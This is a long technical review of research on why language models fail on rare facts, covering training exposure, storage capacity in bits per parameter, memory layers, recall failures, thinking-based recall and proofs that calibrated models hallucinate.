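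Other results support the idea that later training overwrites earlier facts. When the researchers processed 128 sequences per step instead of 2,048, the model received many more updates for the same amount of text. Each mention then had a larger immediate effect, but the estimated threshold fell to between 2 and 9 billion tokens. Larger models also gained more from each mention, but a model gained no more late in training than it had earlier. Chang and colleagues therefore suggest that long training helps mainly by providing more mentions of more facts, rather than by making the model a better learner.

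Zucchet and colleagues think the overwriting probably happens in the feed-forward layers, where new keys and values disturb the old ones. When they trained a model on new people, it lost facts about the original ones, but its attention patterns hardly changed. A toy network with a single feed-forward layer and no attention forgot in much the same way. Mixing some of the original biographies into the new training reduced the final loss of knowledge but did not prevent the early drop. Ordinary pretraining constantly repeats facts about Dante in this way, but it seldom repeats facts about an obscure poet.

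The timing of a mention also matters. The early stall in their experiments lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, perhaps because a model needs several biographies of the same person to learn that a birthplace belongs to that person in particular. The researchers conclude that the finished model retains none of the data it saw before the stall ended, so it would retain nothing about someone whose only biography appeared before then. Their models were small, however, and the stall may take up a much smaller part of training in a large one.

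### How many facts the weights can hold

A model could also store rare facts poorly because its weights are full. Researchers test this by measuring knowledge in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. A birthday without the year has 365 possible values, so it holds log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. A model that gives the right date a probability of one in eight still has 3 bits of uncertainty, so it has learned about 5.5 bits.

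Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Besides a name and a pronoun, each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. These details and the pronoun amounted to 47.6 bits per person. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none stored more than 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, the limit fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

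The models could use most of this knowledge to answer questions. Memorising sentences does not guarantee this ability. After further training on questions about half of the people, the models could answer questions about the other half, with a modest loss of accuracy only in those close to their maximum capacity.

Other methods give different figures. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, using random data because it has no patterns a model could learn instead of memorizing. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses a similar method and reports only 0.78 bits per parameter for tiny transformers learning random labels. A real model's capacity probably depends on its design, its training and the kind of data, so these figures are best treated as a range.

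Now suppose a model had to learn the birthdays of a billion people. These hold 8.5 billion bits, so at 1 to 2 bits per parameter the model would need about 4 to 9 billion parameters. It would also need to connect each date to a name. Allen-Zhu and Li include the cost of learning which names exist, which for *N* people whose names come from *M* possibilities is roughly

**bits for names = N × log₂ (M / N)**

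With a trillion possible names, recording which ones are on the list adds about 10 bits per person, more than the birthday takes. A model that was only asked about people on the list could avoid storing much of this information, but then it couldn't tell who was missing from the list.

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Parameters for a billion birthdays | Parameters including names |
|---|---|---|---|
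| Morris and colleagues, random data | 3.6 | 2.4 billion | 5.1 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 4.3 billion | 9.3 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 8.5 billion | 18.5 billion |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random labels | 0.78 | 11 billion | 24 billion |

Even the largest of these figures is only about 4% of DeepSeek-V3's parameter count. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a 7-billion-parameter model storing 2 bits per parameter could hold 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. This is an informal estimate, based on about 20 billion words of text, and a real model also needs parameters for grammar, reasoning and code. But the margin is wide enough that a large model should have room for a very large number of rare facts.

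### Whether exposure or capacity is the limit

One of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments comes close to separating the two. They took one eighth of the training text from biographies they wanted the model to learn and the rest from biographies of 100 million other invented people. The useful facts still appeared 100 times each, but the amount the model could store about them fell by as much as a factor of 20. The other biographies had not filled up the weights, since most of those people never came up during training and the model learned almost nothing about those who did. Instead, their biographies made the useful facts much harder to learn.

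More exposure largely solved the problem. When each useful fact appeared 300 times, the model stored a third as much as a model trained on 100 appearances of each fact without the extra biographies. At 1,000 appearances, it stored less by a factor of only 1.3. When the extra text instead repeated facts about just 1,000 people, it did no harm. Starting every useful biography with a special marker also helped, reducing the loss at 100 appearances from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. In real training, a site name such as "wikipedia.org" could serve as the marker.

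Much of the web resembles the harmful mixture, with many facts that hardly ever recur. A large model's knowledge of rare facts is therefore probably limited more by exposure than by capacity. Consistent with this, Zucchet and colleagues found that changing only the order of the training data, so that the model started with a subset of the people and saw the rest later, left the same model with more knowledge at the end.

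A model's recall of a fact depends on how often it has seen that particular fact, not just how often it has seen the subject. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on facts about institutions, landmarks and places. For the most prominent of these, the models identified the name 73% of the time but gave the right founding or opening year only 47% of the time. For the most obscure, the figures were much closer, at 30% and 26%. A famous bridge's name appears in every text about it, but few of those texts mention the year it opened.

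Model size still matters when exposure is the limit. Chang and colleagues found that a larger model gains more from each mention, so it can reach a usable level of knowledge with fewer mentions. Architecture matters too, particularly for less common facts. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, removing all the feed-forward layers barely affected capacity per parameter at 1,000 exposures, but reduced it by a factor of more than 1.5 at 100. The LLaMA architecture matched GPT-2 at 1,000 exposures, but at 100, GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much.

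### Adding memory layers

Developers can also give a model more storage without much more computation. An ordinary feed-forward layer compares its input with every key, so doubling the keys doubles the work. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) avoids this by building each key from two halves. With 1,000 options for each half, the layer has a million keys but finds the best match by searching two short lists. It then reads only a handful of values, and training updates only those. A 12-layer model with one such memory outperformed a 24-layer model without one and ran twice as fast.

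In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to 128 billion memory parameters. Their models outperformed ordinary ones that used more than twice as much computation, with the largest gains on factual tasks. The models also outperformed mixtures of experts with the same computation and number of parameters, so the benefit came from the memory design as well as the extra storage.

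A more recent version, called Engram, uses a fixed formula to look up the last few tokens, which might be the pieces of a name, in a large table (*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, 2026). A gate then compares the retrieved entries with the model's current vector and reduces their effect if they don't fit the context. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), the gate tends to open for names made of several tokens and for fixed phrases. DeepSeek has built Engram into two layers of its DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash model.

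It is unclear how much memory layers help with rare facts. *Lngram* (2026) compared models with about 2 billion parameters and found that lookup memory helped mainly on MMLU, SciQ and PIQA. These benchmarks cover academic subjects, science and everyday physical reasoning, and much of that knowledge is common in training data. A fact still has to appear in the training data for a memory layer to store it. Memory layers could make the effect of each mention last longer, because an update that changes only a few entries should disturb fewer other facts. Testing this would require comparing models with and without memory layers on facts sorted by how many training documents mention them.

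### Later models and the forecast of 10¹⁸ parameters

The main objection to the storage view is that later models are far better at rare facts, despite being far smaller than Kandpal and colleagues forecast. The clearest evidence comes from Li's test of 201 models on about 1,300 questions, which Li sorted into seven tiers of difficulty by giving them to six models of increasing strength. Only the strongest of the six, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered the sixth-tier questions correctly, and none of them answered the seventh-tier questions correctly.

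OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 67% of the questions in the sixth tier. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and is the largest openly released model in the test, answered 16.5% without thinking first. Among the open models, accuracy in this tier rose by only 7.7 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, starting from DeepSeek's score, an open model would need well over 10¹⁸ parameters to reach 67%. But Li estimates from GPT-5.5's overall accuracy that it has the knowledge of an open model with roughly 5 trillion parameters, or 15 trillion at the upper end of the range. OpenAI has not published GPT-5.5's actual parameter count.

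The straight line is probably the mistake. Li models accuracy in each tier as an S-shaped curve:

**accuracy = L / (1 + e^(−k (log N − m)))**

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *L* is the highest accuracy the curve can reach, *k* sets its steepness, and *m* is the value of log *N* at which accuracy reaches half of *L*. Accuracy rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. A line fitted to the slow early part greatly overestimates the size needed for high accuracy, and the BLOOM models may have been on that part of the curve for rare facts. The forecast also assumed that future models would differ from BLOOM only in size, so it did not account for better data or longer training.

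Defenders of the storage view can accept that the forecast failed, because their view predicts that later models will improve. Larger models learn more from each mention, and longer training usually supplies more mentions. Li's results across all tiers support the role of size. Among 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points of accuracy. In mixtures of experts, total parameters predicted accuracy better than the parameters active for each token. At a fixed size, accuracy rose by a statistically insignificant 0.13 points a month, compared with about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning. Improved training methods have therefore made models of a given size much better at reasoning without noticeably increasing the number of facts they can state.

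That last result counts slightly against the claim that exposure is the main limit. If it were, newer models should know more rare facts than older ones of the same size, because they have generally trained on much more text. But the extra text may be mostly code, mathematics and other material that rarely mentions the facts in Li's test. Alternatively, capacity may limit the smaller models, even if the largest have spare capacity.

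Defenders can also point out that very rare facts are still hard for models. Even the strongest models answered only about 22–28% of the questions in the seventh tier, and thinking before answering did not help there, as one would expect if the facts were missing from the weights. By comparison, the rare facts that Calderon and colleagues found in recent models all come from Wikipedia. However, the seventh tier is a somewhat unfair test because Li filled it with questions that all six models used to sort the questions had missed. Some of the correct answers may also be lucky guesses.

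The sixth tier is harder to reconcile with the storage view. When DeepSeek V4 Pro could think before answering, its accuracy there rose from 16.5% to 46.4%, although its weights were the same. Some of the increase may reflect a greater willingness to answer. Such large gains were also unusual. Across 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, the average gain over all tiers was 2.3 points, and some models did worse. Li's scoring counts each refusal as a miss, which can also make a model appear to know less than it does. In the fifth tier, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. A low score on closed-book questions therefore doesn't show that the facts are missing from the weights.

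## The view that rare facts are stored but hard to reach

Calderon and colleagues distinguish facts missing from a model's weights ("empty shelves") from stored facts that the model fails to produce ("lost keys"). They argue that the strongest recent models are missing few facts, at least among those in Wikipedia, and that most of their errors now come from failing to produce facts they have stored.

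### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues separate the two cases by testing each fact both in conditions that resemble training and in ordinary questions. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. For example, one of its articles includes the information that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money.

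Two tasks test encoding. In one, the model receives the article's text up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue it. In the other, it receives much the same text followed by a question about the bassist's name. The text averages 116 words and doesn't contain the answer. Four more questions test recall without any text. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, and two reversed questions ask which band Paterson formed. Each pair has one question close to the article's wording and one worded as a user might ask it. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

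Each model answered every question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers. The grade for a question leaves out abstentions and answers too vague to judge:

**grade = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)**

A model *encodes* a fact if it scores above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tasks, and *knows* the fact if it scores above 0.5 on each of the four recall questions. Calderon and colleagues require more for knowledge because they think one success in a training-like context is enough to show storage, but knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction.

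They measure encoding only without thinking, because a model that thinks first might work out an answer it had not stored. They measure knowledge both with and without thinking, which gives five possible profiles for a fact. The table shows the share of facts in each profile for four of the 13 models. Gemma 3 is a family of small open models from Google.

| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 (27B) | Gemma 3 (1B) |
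|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they fail to recall about a quarter to a third of all facts, and with thinking they still fail on 11–12%. GPT-5.2 encodes 92%, but recall failures make up more than 70% of its errors.

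In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fall from 85% to 23% as the models grow from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, while recall failures become more common. Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more facts but do not necessarily get better at recalling them. Their figures also support the reading that recall improves with size, since the 1B model directly recalls about 6% of the facts it encodes and the 27B model recalls 47%. Recall failures rise partly because the larger model encodes many more facts that it could fail to recall.

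### Rare facts and reversed questions

Gemini 3 Pro encodes 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth, a difference of 5 points. Among the facts it encodes, it directly recalls 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a difference of 21 points.

Multiplying the two rates gives the share of facts that Gemini 3 Pro both encodes and directly recalls, which is about 84% for popular facts and 60% for rare ones. If the model encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, the share for rare facts would rise only to 63%. By this measure, weaker recall accounts for nearly all of the gap between popular and rare facts.

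The recall gap is clearly larger than the encoding gap in 10 of the 13 models. In the other three, the smallest Gemma models, failure to store facts matters much more. That fits the results of the document-count experiments, which used older models.

Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 answers the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encodes and the reversed ones for 74%. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions are no harder, and nine of the 13 models do better on them. Calderon and colleagues regard the reversal curse as a failure of recall, since the models can recognise answers they can't produce.

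The multiple-choice results don't fully support that conclusion. When "Love and Money" appears among the options, the model can start from the band and recall Paterson, in the same order as the article, so it doesn't need to recall the band from Paterson's name. Many of these facts may also appear in the opposite order elsewhere in the training data, a possibility Berglund and colleagues ruled out by using invented facts.

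### Why thinking helps with single-step facts

Thinking can help a model recall a fact, even when the question doesn't require a series of steps as a mathematical problem does. Naming the bassist of Love and Money is one such question. In models trained to think, thinking recovers 40–65% of the facts that they encode but can't directly recall, and less than 20% of the facts that they don't encode. Gemini 3 Pro gains most on rare facts, where thinking raises recall from about 63% to 83%, compared with 85% to 96% on popular ones.

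Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why thinking helps. It might make answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by chance. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, or it might help the model reach a fact it has stored. More variety would produce a correct answer only occasionally, but models trained to think became more consistent. Inference should also work for facts the model hasn't encoded, but thinking helped much less with those. They therefore favour the third explanation.

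The benefit seems to depend on training. Merely prompting Gemma models to reason step by step made their answers more varied without making their recall more reliable. The models more often gave at least one correct answer in eight attempts, but were less often correct nearly every time.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied what the intermediate text contributes by using models in which thinking can be switched on and off. They drew 100 answers to each of 2,000 short factual questions. Even over many attempts, the models were more likely to give the right answer at least once with thinking on, in some cases nearly twice as likely. Questions labelled as complex gained no more than simple ones, although there were too few complex questions for a precise comparison.

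Part of the gain comes from extra computation. A model runs through all its layers for every token it writes, so writing more text before the answer gives it more computation. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of questions built from templates. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered, not just the switch to thinking mode.

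Ordinary thinking reached 27.9% and 56.9%. The filler therefore produced most of the gain in single-answer accuracy, but it never fully matched ordinary thinking over repeated attempts. On SimpleQA Verified, results improved with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

The content of the thinking helps as well. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking switched off, the model named Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then took the facts from this list, removed the one that gave the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking switched off. The model again answered Birendra. When they replaced the facts with meaningless filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

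Gekhman and colleagues call this effect factual priming. Related facts also outperformed filler across both question sets. The account of recall in transformers suggests that related facts help because each related name gives the feed-forward layers another position at which to add associations, and attention can draw on all of these when the model writes its answer.

Priming can also mislead, because the model may fabricate the related facts. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of final answers were correct when all the intermediate facts were true, but only 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably cause more errors at both stages, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. They estimate that keeping only the attempts with true intermediate facts would raise accuracy on SimpleQA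 Verified to 31.3%.

Models don't make full use of thinking by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that explicitly telling models to think step by step improved their recall, even when they had already been trained to reason. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, also improved their recall of facts.

### Looking for stored facts inside the model

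A model's internal vectors may show that it has stored a fact it never states. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge. They took three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and measured how well the model ranked correct answers above incorrect ones:

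**knowledge of a fact = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer**

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of the answer itself or of the word "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. For an internal score, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to judge answers from the model's internal vectors. The probe ranked answers better than every external score, by 40% on average, with a range from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

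For example, Gemma 2 gave BMW a probability of 76% when asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, an answer that Gemma never gave in 1,000 attempts. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced it.

However, recognising an answer takes less information than producing it. Choosing among eight candidates takes 3 bits, while choosing among 10,000 authors takes about 13. The weights could hold enough information about a book to favour its real author over a few others, but not enough to produce the author's name. A supporter of the storage view could reasonably call such a fact partly stored.

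Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on PopQA, a collection of questions about subjects of widely varying popularity. When a model failed, they checked whether the first token of the correct answer stood out, in the vectors of the model's middle layers, from the first tokens of other answers of the same type. A trained probe found the correct token in 27–31% of failures, compared with 10–15% for a control probe trained on random labels. The vectors therefore contain a trace of the answer in some failures, but the probe found none in most of them.

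The researchers also edited the vector from which the model chooses its first token, raising the support for the correct token to the level typical of successful answers. The correct token then ranked first in 83–92% of failures, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. In five Qwen3 models, the edit moved the correct token to first place in 47–85% of failures.

This edit is weak evidence for storage because the researchers have to know the answer before they can make the edit. It also worked no better on failures where the correct token was readable in the middle layers than on other failures. Even with the right first token, the eight main models got the full answer right in only 31–38% of the failures. These results come from a revised version of the paper, which corrects an error in reading the final vectors and withdraws an earlier claim that different models fail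 for different reasons.

Comparing prompt formats gives better evidence. Ruscio and Thompson asked models 500 questions and found that each model answered 18 to 45 of them correctly in one format but not in another. Copying an internal vector from the successful run into the failed one restored the correct first token in 56–89% of cases, compared with at most 12% for a vector from a different question. The model had evidently stored these facts, and the format determined whether it could retrieve them, but they make up less than a tenth of the questions.

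### How much of the gap comes from the test

WikiProfile counts a fact as encoded if the model passes at least one of two encoding tasks, but as known only if it answers all four recall questions correctly. These definitions make encoding look better than recall. Suppose a model has an independent 90% chance of passing each task, whether it is continuing an article or answering a bare question. It would appear to encode 99% of facts (1 − 0.1²) and know only 66% (0.9⁴), even though recall is no harder for it than encoding.

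By the same calculation, if the chance of passing each task is 96% for popular facts and 89% for rare ones, the encoding rates are 99.8% and 98.8%, a difference of 1 point. The rates of knowing are 85% and 63%, a difference of 22 points, which is about the size of the recall gap in Gemini 3 Pro. Real results on the same fact tend to agree, so the true effect must be smaller. Calderon and colleagues' main findings held when they tried other thresholds for the grade, but changing the threshold doesn't remove the mismatch between requiring one success in two for encoding and four in four for knowing.

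A fairer comparison uses only the direct questions, which have the same answers as the encoding tasks. On these, GPT-5 fails to recall 17% of the facts it encodes, down from the headline figure of about 35%, which also counts the reversed questions. That is still several times the 4–5% of facts it fails to encode, so a substantial recall problem probably remains.

The evidence from thinking has a similar weakness. A model that encodes a fact may narrowly fail just one of the four recall questions, while a model that doesn't encode it is likely to fail all four. Thinking would therefore recover more of the encoded facts even if it only made every question slightly easier, because it would have fewer answers to fix.

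A knowledgeable model might also infer a missing name from details in the supplied text. The passage about Love and Money, for example, gives the band's country, city, year and style, and names three other members. The researchers screened out answers that seemed easy to guess, and Gemma 3 1B encodes only 14% of the facts, so a weak model can't infer most of the answers from the passages. A stronger model could still infer more from them.

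Even if the model infers nothing from the passage, the passage can help by ruling out competing answers. In the earlier example of a poet's birthplace, a score advantage of 3 gave the right city a 50% chance against 20 equally likely rivals. If the passage leaves only three of those rivals, the same advantage gives the right city an 87% chance, although the fact is stored no more strongly. The model would encode this fact under Calderon and colleagues' definition, but it might well fail the question without the passage. "Stored but hard to reach" and "thinly stored" may therefore sometimes describe the same weakly stored fact.

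Wikipedia is also a mild test of how models handle rare facts. Calderon and colleagues chose it partly because they wanted facts that models were likely to encode, so that they could measure encoding even in small models. Developers commonly include Wikipedia in training data, often more than once, and other websites copy its articles. The researchers caution that their findings may not extend to other collections.

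### Facts from discarded web pages

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, looked for less familiar material by searching web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data. They found contradictory reports about the same fact and wrote 1,094 questions, each with at least two accepted answers. For example, sources give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 or 27 August 1910. They asked models to give every value they remembered, or say that they knew none. An answer counted as complete if it included all the reported values and partial if it included only some.

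The strongest of the 32 models gave at least one accepted answer to about 97–98% of the questions. This is limited evidence that the finding of nearly complete storage extends beyond Wikipedia. Many of the subjects are famous, including Marilyn Monroe and Frederick Douglass, and the researchers kept a question only if authoritative sources such as Wikipedia supported each answer. The facts on these low-exposure pages were therefore often widely covered elsewhere. Each question also had two accepted answers, which made it easier to get one right.

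Giving a complete answer, with every account, is harder because one account is usually less common than the other. The best model, Kimi K3, gave complete answers to 52% of the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did so for about 50%. For 206 questions (19%), no model gave every account. One of these questions was how many votes a New Zealand marriage bill received at its first reading, which sources reported as either 78 or 80.

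Pan and colleagues then counted the documents in a public web collection that supported each account. With the count for the more common account held fixed, an increase of one standard deviation in documents supporting the rarer account was associated with a 15 percentage point higher share of complete answers. This agrees with the document-count experiments. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) similarly found that recall of scholarly references depended on both model size and how well the training data covered the topic.

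Like the document-count experiments, these correlations are compatible with either view. GPT-5.6 Sol could evidently reach some of the accounts it had left out, because thinking raised its share of complete answers by 14 points. Thinking can also make a model drop an account. Qwen3.5-2B gave both 1817 and 1818 as possible birth years for Frederick Douglass without thinking, but settled on 1818 with thinking. A missing account therefore doesn't prove that the model has not stored it, and the benchmark has no encoding test to check whether it has.

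Thinking did not help on Li's hardest questions, which suggests missing storage more than failed recall. The evidence therefore supports the recall view well for strong models and facts with moderate exposure, but much less for the rarest facts.

### What would decide between the two views

The most direct test would apply the WikiProfile method to a model with public training data, such as OLMo. Researchers could choose facts that appear in one, ten, a hundred or a thousand of its training documents. For each fact, they would cut off one of those documents just before the answer, ask the model to continue it, and then ask ordinary questions about the fact with and without thinking.

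If rare facts are too thinly stored, encoding should drop steeply as fewer documents mention a fact, and thinking should do little to help models recall the rarest facts. If rare facts are stored but hard to reach, encoding should stay high while recall falls, and thinking should recover many of them. If encoding and recall weaken together and the supplied text helps throughout, the models probably have partial traces of the facts, and the choice between the two views is largely a matter of definition.

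The test would need the same pass criterion for encoding and recall, and a set of similar documents kept out of training to measure how often a model can complete a passage by inference alone. The main difficulty is that models with public training data are generally weaker than the best commercial ones. Calderon and colleagues found large encoding gaps in small models, so evidence that OLMo stores few rare facts might not apply to GPT-5. The developer of a leading model could avoid this problem by running the test on its own training data.

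Researchers can also control how often a fact appears in training by planting invented facts. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), a study of how low-precision arithmetic affects the learning of rare facts, uses biographies of invented people. Each person appears a known number of times, in new wording each time, and some runs mix the biographies with ordinary web text. The researchers then check whether the model can complete a statement about the person's birthplace or birthday. The model can't infer these details from general knowledge because they are invented.

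Researchers could add ordinary questions to this design and let the model think before answering, which would show how many exposures it needs to encode a fact and how many more it needs to recall it. They could then train the model by reinforcement learning on questions about other people. If it became better at recalling the planted facts without seeing them again, it must already have stored them.

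## The view that models guess because training and scoring favour it

Kalai and colleagues give a two-part explanation of why a model that lacks a fact, or can't retrieve it, often invents an answer instead of saying so. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate the distribution of its training text, and they prove that a good imitation will include false statements about facts the model has never seen. The proof doesn't depend on the transformer design or on predicting one word at a time. Post-training could stop models from inventing answers, but developers judge them largely by tests that give no credit for "I don't know", which favours guessing.

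### Why a good predictor writes falsehoods

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives an earlier version of the proof. Its example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A model used for predictive text should give "sandwich" and "salad" high probabilities after "tuna". But if the same model writes such sentences unprompted, nearly all will be false, because it combines plausible people, meals and days at random.

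The proof requires the model to be calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. This requirement is modest, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average every day also meets it.

Kalai and colleagues need only a weak form of calibration. They take all the answers to which the model gives more than a certain probability, and compare how often these occur in its output and in the training text:

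**δ = | share of the model's output above the threshold − share of the training text above the threshold |**

Pretraining should make δ small. Suppose these answers make up 70% of the model's output but 80% of the training text. Raising their probabilities slightly and lowering the rest would make the training text more probable, which is what pretraining optimises for, so training should continue to shrink the difference until it is nearly gone. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. This fits the expectation, though the tests measured a different kind of calibration.

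### From writing answers to judging them

A model could avoid all errors by answering every question with "I don't know", or by repeating sentences from an error-free training set. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that matches the distribution of text usually can't do this. Their proof uses the model as a judge of whether answers are valid.

The judge sees questions paired with answers. Half the pairs come from the training distribution, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and the other half have a wrong answer chosen at random. The model accepts an answer if it gives that answer a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible wrong answers. For a birthday without the year, there are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. When every question has the same number of valid and wrong answers, the result is

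**share of generated answers that are false ≥ 2 × share of pairs misjudged − valid answers / wrong answers − δ**

The judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept a wrong date, which means the model gives that date a probability above 1/364. That date makes up only 1/728 of the judge's test for that question, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's generation errors as to the judge's errors. The judge can also reject a true date, which means the model gives that date a low probability. A calibrated model must give low-probability answers about the same total probability as they have in the training text. Little of that total can go to the true date, so most of it goes to false ones.

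Suppose 20% of birthday questions concern people who never appeared in training. A calibrated model with no other clue gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold, so the judge rejects every true date for these people. Those dates make up 10% of the test, because half of the test consists of random errors. Doubling that gives 20%, which is almost exactly how often the model will state a wrong birthday, since it guesses on 20% of the questions and is wrong 364 times out of 365.

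The same inequality also covers errors that aren't caused by missing facts. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it can't use "She" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" rather than "his mind". If the "he" and "she" versions of this sentence are equally common, the model must get at least half of them wrong. Kalai and colleagues also attribute DeepSeek-V3's miscounting of the Ds in DEEPSEEK to a poor model rather than missing knowledge. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spells the word out and counts correctly.

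### The singleton-rate bound

Kalai and colleagues apply this result to arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. In their definition, the correct answer to each question is chosen at random from equally likely options, independently of the answers to other questions. The training text gives this answer with some fixed probability and otherwise gives "I don't know". There is only one way to write each answer.

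The errors then depend on the missing mass, the probability that the next example will answer a question that the training data never answered. Nobody can observe this directly, but Alan Turing devised an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953. It is the share of training examples whose fact occurs exactly once. The estimate works because removing a random example leaves the data without that fact exactly when the fact occurred only once.

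For questions and answers, this estimate is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. Suppose the data has ten birthday statements: five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about two other people. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%, even though two of the four people appear only once, because the rate is a share of statements. The chance that the next statement is about someone new is therefore about 20%.

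The bound is

**err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ**

In this bound, *err* is the share of the model's answers that are false when questions come up as often as they do in the training distribution, and *sr* is the singleton rate. min|*E*| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The 2 in the numerator is the number of valid responses, which are the correct answer and "I don't know". *N* is the number of training examples, ln is the natural logarithm, and δ is the miscalibration defined above. The term with *N* allows for chance, since the singleton rate is an estimate. The bound holds with at least 99% probability over the random choice of facts and training examples.

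The table works this out for birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%.

| | 100 million examples | 1 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Subtract 2/364 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Subtract the allowance for chance | 1.5% | 11.8% |
| Lower limit on false answers, before subtracting δ | 18.0% | 7.7% |

With only 100,000 examples, the allowance for chance is about 33%, so the bound no longer implies any errors. Kalai and colleagues also show that the limit is close to the best possible one. They construct a calibrated model that, with the same 99% probability, has an error rate of at most

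**sr − sr / (max|E| + 1) + 13 / √N**

where max|*E*| is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. For 100 million birthday examples, this is about 20.1%.

Kalai and Vempala's original bound didn't cover questions or abstentions. Extending it to include them shows that abstentions in the training text don't solve the problem. For each question, the constructed model says "I don't know" as often as that response appears in the text, whether or not it has seen the answer. It learns how often people abstain, but doesn't learn to abstain when it lacks the fact itself.

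### Facts never seen and facts seen once

The bound uses facts seen once in training only to estimate how much remains unseen, and it does not imply that models must get those facts wrong. In the updated paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) construct a model that memorises every answer it sees, even once, and errs only on questions whose answers it has never seen. The abstract can suggest otherwise, because it attributes unavoidable errors to facts "lacking repeated support in training data (such as one-off details)".

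The theorem therefore explains fabrication about unseen facts. It doesn't explain why a model would invent a poet's birthplace when three training documents mention it, because a model with perfect memory would answer correctly. Explaining that error requires the storage view or the recall view. If the three mentions leave no usable trace in the weights, or the model fails to recall the fact when asked, it is in much the same position as with a poet it has never seen. Real models forget or fail to recall many facts, so their error rates before post-training may be well above the theorem's bound.

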